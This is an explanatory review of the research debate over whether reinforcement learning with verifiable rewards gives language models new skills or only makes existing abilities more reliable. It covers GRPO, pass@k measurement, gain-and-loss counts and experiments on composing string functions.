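# Does reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teach language models new skills? Evidence from synthetic, generated and initially unsolved tasks

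## How training on checkable answers works, and what would count as a new skill

A large language model gets most of what it knows from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, and for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, one of their main methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and the model's parameters are updated to make the answers that passed more likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early "reasoning models", made the approach prominent.

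Researchers broadly agree that RLVR raises scores, but they disagree about whether training teaches the model to do something it could not do before or only makes it more likely to produce right answers it already gave now and then. Because of how the training works, an accuracy figure cannot show which explanation is correct.

### One step of training

He, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *RESYN*, trained a model on 418 kinds of automatically written puzzle. One kind asks for the cheapest path through a grid of random digits, from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, moving only right or down:

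```
2 7 3 1
5 1 8 4
3 6 2 9
1 4 7 2
```

The path with the lowest total, 24, runs down the left edge and then along the bottom. A solver that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lower number gets 25. The checking program, or verifier, computes the true minimum, extracts the number from the model's response and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so answers of 25 and 3,000 both score 0. A second program, the generator, takes a difficulty setting and makes a grid whose side is that setting plus two. The problems from one such generator form a task family. Task families suit experiments on new skills because experimenters can generate as many fresh problems as they want and control the difficulty.

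A training step on one problem then runs as follows.

1. The current model samples a group of answers to the same problem. Each complete answer, reasoning included, is a rollout.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. The parameters shift so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

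The updated model then samples answers to the next batch of problems, so the training data change as the model does.

A common algorithm for steps 3 and 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network of about the same size to estimate how well the model should have done on a problem. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average as the yardstick:

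advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The original experiments sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a trained reward model. RLVR uses the same calculation but replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers.

Take a group of eight in which one rollout passes. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is about 0.331. The success gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65. Each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule for a group of size G with n successes: each success gets √((G−n)/n) and each failure −√(n/(G−n)). For groups of eight that gives:

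| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or failure within a group has a strong effect on the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. In the basic version, every token of a rollout also carries the same advantage, so a lucky correct answer reinforces any bad steps it contains, and a failed answer makes any good steps it contains less likely. Only repetition over many groups separates the good steps from the bad ones.

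### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0, and so are the mean and the standard deviation. The formula would then divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes. All eight advantages are then exactly 0, and the model learns nothing about the problem from these rollouts.

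Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call this stall the zero-reward barrier. A new skill would show most clearly on problems that the model never solves before training, but the algorithm gets no signal from those problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes ordinary RLVR's tendency to stay within what the model could already do to this lack of signal, because without a correct rollout there is no successful reasoning to reinforce.

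The barrier is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic, partly because it depends on the size of the group. For this reason, *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a problem "zero-hit" only relative to the number of rollouts drawn. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail every try in a group of eight 92% of the time, but in a group of 64 only 53% of the time. A group with no successes is therefore weak evidence that the model can't solve the problem.

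The model can still change when the reward signal vanishes. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty, a term that pulls the model back towards a frozen reference copy of itself. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this pull continues without a reward signal, so the model may drift or even unlearn on hard problems. Other problems in the batch can have a more useful effect, because they all train the same parameters and progress on one can change the odds of solving another. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) reports that hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solved. Adding easier problems to the mix can trigger this change.

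All-fail groups seem to go with poor results. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems in each batch on which every rollout failed and the model's relative performance across checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). This doesn't show that all-fail groups caused the poor performance, since a weaker model will also produce more of them.

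### Learning from successes only

Experimenters who want to know what reinforcement learning itself contributes usually compare it with rejection fine-tuning (RFT). RFT samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. Offline RFT takes all its answers from the original model, while online RFT keeps sampling new ones from the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* found that the two performed about equally well early in training but that online RFT was clearly better later, which makes sense because the trained model's answers take time to diverge from the original's.

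Online RFT can use the same problems, verifier and number of rollouts as GRPO, but it doesn't train on failures. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight pass, and a faulty shortcut appears in two of the four successes and three of the four failures. RFT trains the model to imitate the successes, including the shortcut in two of them. Under GRPO, each success counts +1 and each failure −1, so the net push on the shortcut is 2 − 3 = −1, and it becomes rarer. Abdulsalam and colleagues give the general rule that GRPO promotes a feature when it is more frequent among the successes than among the failures for the same problem, and suppresses it when it is less frequent.

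RFT is still a strong alternative to GRPO. Abdulsalam and colleagues also show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, online RFT moves the parameters in the same direction as reinforcement learning on a pass/fail reward. If RFT matches GRPO in an experiment, imitating the model's own correct answers was enough to produce the gain. RFT also faces the zero-reward barrier, because a group with no correct answers leaves it nothing to imitate.

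### Counting what a model can solve

A single attempt per problem measures how reliable a model is. To measure whether it can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try repeatedly and calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early programming model, on 164 problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

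The obvious way to measure pass@4 is to draw four answers and see whether one passes, but the result then depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 16 answers of which 2 are correct, and k = 4, there are C(14, 4) = 1,001 all-wrong sets out of C(16, 4) = 1,820. The fraction is 0.55, so pass@4 is 0.45.

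The counting formula is right on average because each set of k answers gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and the formula averages over all such sets, as Walder and Karkhanis (2025) explain in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. Using the observed success rate, 2/16, to compute 1 − (1 − 0.125)⁴ instead gives about 0.41, and this method's estimates are too low on average. Walder and Karkhanis also prove that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k, so an unbiased estimate of pass@1024 requires at least 1,024 answers per problem.

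*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made pass@k the central measure in the dispute over RLVR. Guessing can inflate pass@k, and the problem grows with k. In the four-by-four grid above, a path crosses seven cells, so its total is between 7 and 63. A model that guessed a random whole number in that range would have a pass@256 of about 99%. Programming problems with many test cases are much harder to pass by accident. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind a subset of correct answers by hand.

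Plotting pass@k against k before and after training gives two curves, and comparing them distinguishes the competing accounts. For example, a test might have 100 problems. On any one attempt, the starting model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems, a 5% chance on each of another 30, a 0.5% chance on each of another 20, and no chance on the last 30. Training could change the model in two ways. In the first, its chances rise to 95% on the 20 easiest problems and 60% on the next 30, and nothing else changes. In the second, its chances rise by the same amounts on those problems, and it also gains a 10% chance on 15 of the 30 problems it had no chance of solving.

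| Attempts (k) | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 38% | 59% | 70% |
| After the first kind of training | 37% | 52% | 59% | 70% |
| After the second kind of training | 39% | 64% | 74% | 85% |

The figures are invented to illustrate the patterns to look for. In the middle row, the gain is large at one attempt and gone by 128. This is sharpening, in which correct answers that the starting model already sampled become more frequent but no new problem becomes solvable. In the bottom row, a gap of 15 points remains at 1,024 attempts. This is capability expansion, the solving of problems that the starting model does not solve within a stated, large number of attempts. The two trained models differ by only two points at a single attempt, so ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*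 interprets its curves by the same rule. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, reported the sharpening pattern. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers but did not change pass@k.

The curves can hide changes because they average over problems. A model that learned to solve ten problems and lost the ability to solve ten others would show no change at large k. Studies that list which problems the model gained and lost are more informative than studies that only plot the average.

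### Which model is the "base model"?

Papers in this area usually compare the trained model with "the base model", which can mean either a model that has only been pretrained or whatever model the reinforcement learning started from. Yue and colleagues started from pretrained-only models for mathematics and instruction-tuned models for programming. In one programming comparison, they started from a model that had already been trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Prakash and Buvanesh call Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct their base model, although it is instruction-tuned. He and colleagues avoid starting from "the base model Qwen2.5-7B" but call the model they do start from the "base Instruct model".

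The term "starting model" avoids this. It means the checkpoint from which the reinforcement learning begins, whatever training came before.

A purely pretrained model may know how to solve a problem and still fail the verifier because it puts the answer in the wrong format. Training that only fixes the format will then look like a gain in reasoning, which He and colleagues give as a reason for starting from the instruction-tuned version. If the experimenters fine-tuned the model on some operations before the reinforcement learning, a skill can also be new relative to the pretrained model but already present in the starting model.

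### Three things "new skill" can mean

Capability expansion means that the trained model solves problems that the starting model fails to solve within a set number of attempts, such as 1,024. This is the easiest claim to test, but it does not by itself show that the model has learned a new skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all familiar to the model. If the model gets each step right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 12% of the time. The problem then easily counts as newly solved, even though the model has learned no new step and no new way of combining steps.

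Some claims of a new skill are about combination, meaning that the model could already carry out each operation separately and training taught it to join them in a way it did not before. Researchers call the single operations component skills, or atomic skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) stresses that having the components does not guarantee being able to combine them. A model that never samples a full solution may therefore still be within reach of one, because it may have all the parts. Pass@k alone cannot show that a model has learned to combine skills. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that people often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. Their task is Countdown, in which the solver must build an arithmetic expression from given numbers to hit a target. They sort the model's solutions by the structure of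 the expression, so that a structure absent from training counts separately from a longer version of a familiar one.

The most demanding claim is that training gave the model an operation it lacked. In practice, this means that neither the operation nor anything equivalent appears in the model's output or its earlier training. It can't mean that the operation had zero probability, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability. For a commercial or open model, the claim is very hard to establish, since outsiders rarely know what the pretraining text contained. As Abdulsalam and colleagues observe, a behaviour that appears after training may have been absent before, merely improbable, or already present in the pretraining data. They therefore pretrain a small model from scratch on data they generated.

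*OMEGA* (2025), a set of generated mathematics problems, similarly distinguishes between harder versions of a familiar problem, problems that need two separately learned skills at once, and problems that need a new strategy. These meanings of "new skill" need separating because the results differed between them. Reinforcement learning brought strong gains on individual skills, but those gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined two skills, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

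### What might explain the reported gains

Some experiments do report capability expansion, mostly on synthetic or generated tasks, and there are four candidate explanations for why it appears there.

One factor may be how novel the task is. If pretraining text contains little that resembles a task, the model has had little practice at it and has more left to learn from training. Training on standard mathematics problems would then produce sharpening, because the model has already seen thousands like them. If this explanation is right, training should produce more expansion on an unfamiliar task than on a familiar one when the starting model succeeds equally rarely on both.

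Another possible explanation is the problem's difficulty for the starting model. A model that already solves a problem in half its attempts can only become more reliable at it, so expansion can appear only where the starting success rate is close to zero. If difficulty alone explains expansion, hard problems of a familiar kind should show it too, provided training can start making progress on them.

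Prior knowledge may matter more than either. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had already seen worked examples of two-part chains improved at chains of three to five parts. Models that had seen only the separate sub-problems did not improve at all, though they could solve each one. The paper notes a tension with an earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which models that had the component skills did learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. So whether a model learns to combine skills may depend on more than whether it starts with each of them.

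The last candidate is the combination of the reward and the curriculum, which is the choice and order of easier and harder problems. When every attempt at a problem earns zero reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. The same model training on the same hard problem can therefore learn steadily or not at all, depending on whether the training set also includes problems it can sometimes solve, or whether the reward gives partial credit.

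These explanations are hard to separate because generated puzzles tend to be both unfamiliar and difficult, and their adjustable difficulty makes it easy to build a curriculum. A researcher who finds no expansion with competition mathematics but does find it with generated puzzles has usually changed all of these conditions at once.

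## The case that training only makes existing abilities more reliable

Most of the evidence that training only makes existing abilities more reliable comes from established mathematics and programming benchmarks. The central study is still Yue and colleagues' comparison of RLVR-trained models with their starting models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models were clearly better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the starting models caught up and then usually solved more problems.

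### The crossing curves

For mathematics, the main comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Llama-3.1-8B. The SimpleRLZoo project had trained them with GRPO on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues added two more trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, because both scored well on AIME24, a hard American school competition from 2024. They sampled 128 answers per problem on the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on the small, hard ones. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples.

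The trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts, k, grew, and the starting model typically overtook it at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their starting models on AIME24 but ended up behind them. The curves were similar for two programming models and for a vision-language model on mathematics problems with diagrams.

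Models trained by other groups differ in many ways, so Yue and colleagues also ran their own training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, using eight rollouts per problem, and kept another 821 problems for testing.

| | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
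|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The figures for the training problems are probably the best evidence for sharpening. Before training, the model failed all 256 attempts on about a third of these problems. After 450 training steps on the same problems, its first-attempt accuracy had quadrupled, but it solved slightly fewer of them within 256 attempts than before.

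The choice of algorithm made little difference. Models trained with five alternatives to GRPO solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of the test problems within 256 attempts. Every trained model's first-attempt accuracy remained at least 40 percentage points below the starting model's accuracy with 256 attempts, so training was far from making the existing abilities reliable.

The evidence that training shrinks the set of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that training fails to expand it. On MATH500, a 500-problem benchmark, models trained with each of the six algorithms solved slightly more problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). The GRPO model fell below the starting model only after longer training. The starting model left just 19 problems unsolved, which gives some support to the reply that these benchmarks were already within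 its reach.

### Could the curves be misleading?

Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain the starting model's lead, although it would help whichever model produces more varied answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model had 25 such problems and gave at least one sound derivation for 24, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME24, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, the starting model had sound reasoning for five of its six hardest solved problems, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small in both tests.

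Trained models also tend to produce less varied text, so they may waste attempts by repeating themselves. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's helped slightly, as did training with 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, but in both cases the starting model still scored higher at large k. Adding a KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

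### Which problems, and which solutions

Yue and colleagues also listed the problems that each model solved. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model missed four of the starting model's 23 and solved one new problem.

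Solving the same problems doesn't mean solving them in the same way. To test whether the trained model's solutions were new, Yue and colleagues measured their perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | problem and earlier tokens) )

where T is the number of tokens in the solution. A value of 1 means that the starting model would have predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean that it would have been less likely to write the solution. They took two AIME24 problems and sampled 16 responses to each from both models. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own responses, so they looked like text that the starting model readily writes.

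The perplexity evidence is much weaker than the problem lists because it covers only two problems, and averaging over tokens can hide a rare but decisive step. If a solution has 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 under the starting model, its perplexity is 1.053. If the three tokens that introduce the key idea instead have a probability of 0.01 each, the model is almost a million times less likely to write that solution, yet the perplexity rises only to 1.067. Low perplexity therefore doesn't rule out a new idea expressed in familiar language.

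The comparison with distillation is more useful because it checks whether the test can detect new abilities at all. In distillation, a model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed well above its starting model across the whole pass@k curve, while the RLVR version did not. So large-k tests on these benchmarks can detect new abilities. The comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of the same information, though, because the distilled model learned from a stronger model's worked solutions and the RLVR model had only its own attempts and their scores.

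### The support argument

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect these results in *The Invisible Leash?*. The title refers to the idea that the starting model limits what RLVR can achieve. In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes that can occur. The argument is about the support of the starting model's correct answers, and it runs roughly as follows.

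1. RLVR learns only from answers that the current model samples.
2. A correct answer that the model never samples never earns a reward, so no update singles it out for reinforcement.
3. Nothing else in the training makes that answer more likely.
4. The first samples come from the starting model.
5. So correct answers that the starting model cannot produce stay out of reach.

The first two premises describe the algorithm, and they are hard to dispute for on-policy training, where the model learns from its own current samples. Yue and colleagues add a reason why lucky discoveries should be rare. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo Zero could start untrained and find new strategies because the number of possible moves is manageable. The number of possible texts is far larger, so a language model gets useful rewards only because pretraining has already steered it towards sensible answers. When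 the model strays far from what it learned in pretraining, it mostly produces nonsense, which earns no reward, so training discourages straying.

Taken literally, however, the conclusion applies to no real language model, because the softmax, the last stage of the network, gives every string a probability above zero. The starting model's support therefore contains every correct answer to every problem, and the argument rules nothing out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and define the empirical support as the correct answers whose probability exceeds a small threshold. An answer below the threshold is possible but unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples.

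This repair makes the claim testable, but I don't think it leaves a proof of the original conclusion, because a probability that starts below a positive threshold can rise above it. Wu and colleagues show how in an appendix. They consider an idealised form of training that maximises reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model solves a problem with probability c, the best solution has success probability

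new success rate = e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

where a larger β puts more weight on reward and less on staying close. The effect is to multiply the odds of success by e^β. With e^β = 10,000, a starting rate of 1 in 100,000 becomes about 9%. If the starting rate were exactly zero, it would stay at zero.

In this idealised setting, training is pure sharpening because it makes every correct answer more likely by the same factor. The model is right more often, but its mix of correct solutions stays the same. Yet the problem whose success rate rose from 1 in 100,000 to 9% would count as capability expansion in almost any experiment, since the starting model would have about a 99% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. The derivation also implies that pass@k can never fall, so any real losses at large k must come from something the idealisation leaves out, such as finite samples or parameters shared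 across all problems.

The argument is stronger in practice because training uses a finite number of samples, whereas the formula assumes that it takes account of every possible answer, however rare. The Omni-MATH run above processed 128 problems per step from a set of 2,000, so each problem received only about 230 rollouts in 450 steps. If the model's success rate on a problem stays at 1 in 100, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 2%, so the problem will probably contribute nothing to training.

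The third premise, "if nothing else changes it", is the weakest because all the problems train the same parameters. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance, so the full solution appears once in a million attempts. If easier problems reward the first step and raise its probability to one half, the full solution now appears once in 2,000 attempts, even though the model has never solved the hard problem. The support argument doesn't rule this out, and experiments are needed to determine whether it happens often enough to matter.

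### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues therefore count the problems gained and lost after training. For each problem, they check whether the starting model and the trained model each produce at least one correct answer in a large number of samples (4,096 or 8,192 for mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other benchmarks). A problem is gained if only the trained model solves it and lost if only the starting model does.

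| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 samples) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

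Losses exceed gains in every row. The ProRL result is the most striking because Nvidia designed the long training run to keep the model exploring, yet the model still lost more than three problems for each one it gained. Most of the models in the table began from distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, so they had learned long-form reasoning before reinforcement learning started.

A problem that both models solve only once in several thousand attempts can count as a gain or a loss by luck. Luck alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain 175 against 48, but it could easily explain 23 against 16. The totals also include SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, which accounted for 26 of the 163 losses for an earlier ProRL version. Failing to recall an obscure fact in 2,048 tries is not obviously a loss of reasoning ability.

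Wu and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it at several points during training with 256 samples per problem. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300 it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate checkpoints had more gains than losses, but both benchmarks ended with a net loss. Testing only the final checkpoint would miss these temporary gains, which suggest that the result depends on the length of training as well as the method.

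Wu and colleagues compared DAPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates given solutions, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. SFT gained more problems than it lost, while DAPO did the opposite. On Minerva, SFT gained 28 problems and lost 18, while DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. On OlympiadBench, SFT gained 49 and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. This agrees with the distillation result and makes it harder to attribute DAPO's net losses to further training in general.

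The counts leave out the generated puzzles, which Wu and colleagues tested separately with tasks from Reasoning Gym, a library of puzzle generators. The results there were more mixed. On a task about the probabilities of dice rolls, the starting model solved no problems in up to four attempts. With 1,024 attempts, it solved 48%, compared with 100% for ProRL. The starting model also reached 100% when given 8,192 attempts, so stopping at 1,024 would have made training appear to greatly expand what the model could solve.

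On Boxnet, where the model must plan how several agents should move boxes, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, having solved 49.2% of the problems compared with the starting model's 34.5%. On family-relationship puzzles, the starting model overtook ProRL. ProRL solved 84% on the first attempt and the starting model solved 14%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved only 88% and the starting model had solved all of them.

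Formatting could have distorted all of these comparisons. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym data and had learned the answer format the verifier accepted, while the starting model often gave right answers in the wrong format, for instance with spaces between the letters of a palindrome. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and loosened the answer extraction to correct for this. They suggest that the remaining gains may come from better formatting that their corrections missed, or from the model becoming able to carry out several unreliable operations together in one answer. The second explanation would be compatible with the support argument but would still be a real change in what the model can do.

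The paper's subtitle, now "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin", reflects this mixed evidence. According to its limitations section, comparing finished models cannot show which part of the training caused a gain or a loss.

### Evidence from other methods

If the abilities are already present, we should be able to bring them out without RLVR. Karan and Du (2025) report in *Reasoning with Sampling* that they matched RLVR's performance by resampling from the starting model without further training, using the model's own probabilities to choose among continuations. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that RLVR can raise scores even when the rewards are noisy or spurious. A reward that doesn't track correctness can't teach a model correct mathematics, so those gains presumably came from something the model already had.

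Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied the internal activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, at 13 checkpoints of RLVR. They took GSM8K problems that the model had solved correctly and planted an arithmetic error in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator, or rescaling a result. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the error from the activations. If RLVR made the model better at recognizing mistakes, the probes should detect errors more accurately at later checkpoints.

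The probes for the first kind of error scored between 0.798 and 0.840 at every checkpoint, with no clear trend, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Results for the other two kinds were just as flat. A similar probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 when it read the activations at the final answer, but it did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of reasoning errors.

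The result fits the sharpening view, but I would give it modest weight. First-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little new behaviour for any internal change to explain. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the comparison has no starting model and would miss anything that changed before then. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Pass@256 rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more of the 128 test problems. Bangera and Gupta take this as proof that the knowledge was already there, but solving more problems within 256 attempts is, if anything, evidence for expansion.

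*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a field guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, reaches the same conclusion in a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". It also shows that small tests can mislead, describing a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when Verma expanded it to 500 samples. The same caution applies to benchmarks like AIME24, since much of the argument in this debate relies on its 30 problems.

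### What the view predicts for unsolved tasks

The sharpening view predicts that if RLVR trains only on a task the starting model never solves, with a pass/fail reward, the success rate will stay at zero however long the run continues. Better algorithms of the same kind shouldn't help much, because they would still be comparing attempts that all received the same failing reward. Distillation should help, since it supplies correct answers from outside the model.

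If the success rate does rise, this view predicts that the starting model "never" succeeded only because it was sampled too few times. With more samples, it should produce some correct answers, and the gap between the two models should narrow as k grows, as it did on the dice task. This prediction is hard to refute, because a defender can always ask for more samples. It is more useful when the sampling budget has a natural limit. If a model learns to solve a problem within a few hundred rollouts, while its starting model fails in many thousands, ordinary reinforcement of the starting model's rare successes is unlikely to explain the improvement. The signal must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from easier problems in the training set or from credit for partial solutions.

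This view can be right but matter less in practice than it sounds. One Reasoning Gym task asks for a valid colouring of a graph with 20 vertices. Judging by its curve, the starting model solved a typical problem about once in 2,000 attempts, while ProRL solved 88% of the problems on the first try. To a user, only the ProRL model would seem able to do the task. Yet the starting model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts, so most of the improvement counts as sharpening.

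## The case that training combines known skills into new ones: string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence against the sharpening view in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. Before reinforcement learning, they chose 25 small text operations and taught them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time. They then used RLVR to train it on problems that apply one operation to the result of another. The trained model solved longer chains of operations than any it had trained on, including many that the starting model missed in about a thousand attempts.

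### The functions

Each operation is a short Python function that takes a string and returns another. One removes the vowels, one doubles every character, and others sort the characters, rotate them or interlace two strings. Yuan and colleagues replaced the descriptive names with numbers, so `remove_vowels` became `func_2`, and `compress_repeats`, which drops a character that repeats the one before it, became `func_16`. Knowledge of Python doesn't help a model predict what `func_16` does, so the model has to learn that from the experimenters.

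A problem's level is the number of functions it combines. This one is at Level 2:

```
func_16(func_2("seesaw"))
```

The inner function, `func_2`, runs first and removes the vowels, leaving "ssw". `func_16` then drops the repeated "s", so the answer is "sw". The order matters, because running `func_16` first gives "sesaw", and removing the vowels from that gives "ssw". A model that applied only `func_2` would also answer "ssw", and one that applied only `func_16` would answer "sesaw". To get "sw", the model has to recall what both functions do and apply `func_16` to the output of `func_2`.

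### Two stages of training

The first stage taught the model the functions one at a time, using rejection fine-tuning (RFT). Yuan and colleagues generated 50,000 one-function problems on strings of 3 to 10 characters, and the model wrote ten answers to each with the function's code in the prompt. They dropped the problems it always got right, kept its correct answers to the others, and deleted the code from the prompts. Fine-tuning on the resulting examples, about 116,000 in all, therefore required the model to learn what each function does from its numbered name. Everything that follows starts from this fine-tuned model.

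In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names, not their code. The researchers split the 25 functions into two groups, trained the model on problems from one group and tested it on problems from the other. The test chains therefore used functions that the model had learned individually but had not practised during reinforcement learning. The groups overlap slightly, because three pairs of functions compute identical results under different names (there are two ways of rotating a string, for example). This matters little for the main claim, because the model already knew every function from the first stage.

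Reinforcement learning used DAPO, with 16 rollouts per problem, a reward of 1 for the exact output string and 0 for anything else, and no KL penalty. The model learned only from problems it solved in some but not all of the 16 rollouts. One model trained on Level 1 problems, another on Level 2 problems, and a third on an even mixture. The tests had 256 problems at each level from 1 to 8.

### What the model learned

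The model trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy at Level 1 but stayed below 25% at Level 2 and close to zero from Level 3 upwards. Both models trained on Level 2 problems also improved at higher levels. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% at Level 3 and from 1% to 15% at Level 4, with smaller gains at Level 5.

The result for single functions is a problem for the rival explanation that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, that multi-step success emerges because training makes each single step more reliable. If that were the whole explanation, a model with 90% accuracy on single functions should solve about 73% (0.9³) of Level 3 problems, but this one solved almost none. The explanation could still hold if reading the nesting counts as a separate step, but it would then differ little from the claim that the model had to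 learn to combine functions.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether imitation would have worked equally well. They ran RFT on the same Level 2 problems for six rounds, sampling new answers from the latest model in each round.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at Level 2 | Accuracy at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Reinforcement learning, Level 2 problems | 64% | 27% |
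| RFT, Level 2 problems | 15% | never above 2.6% |

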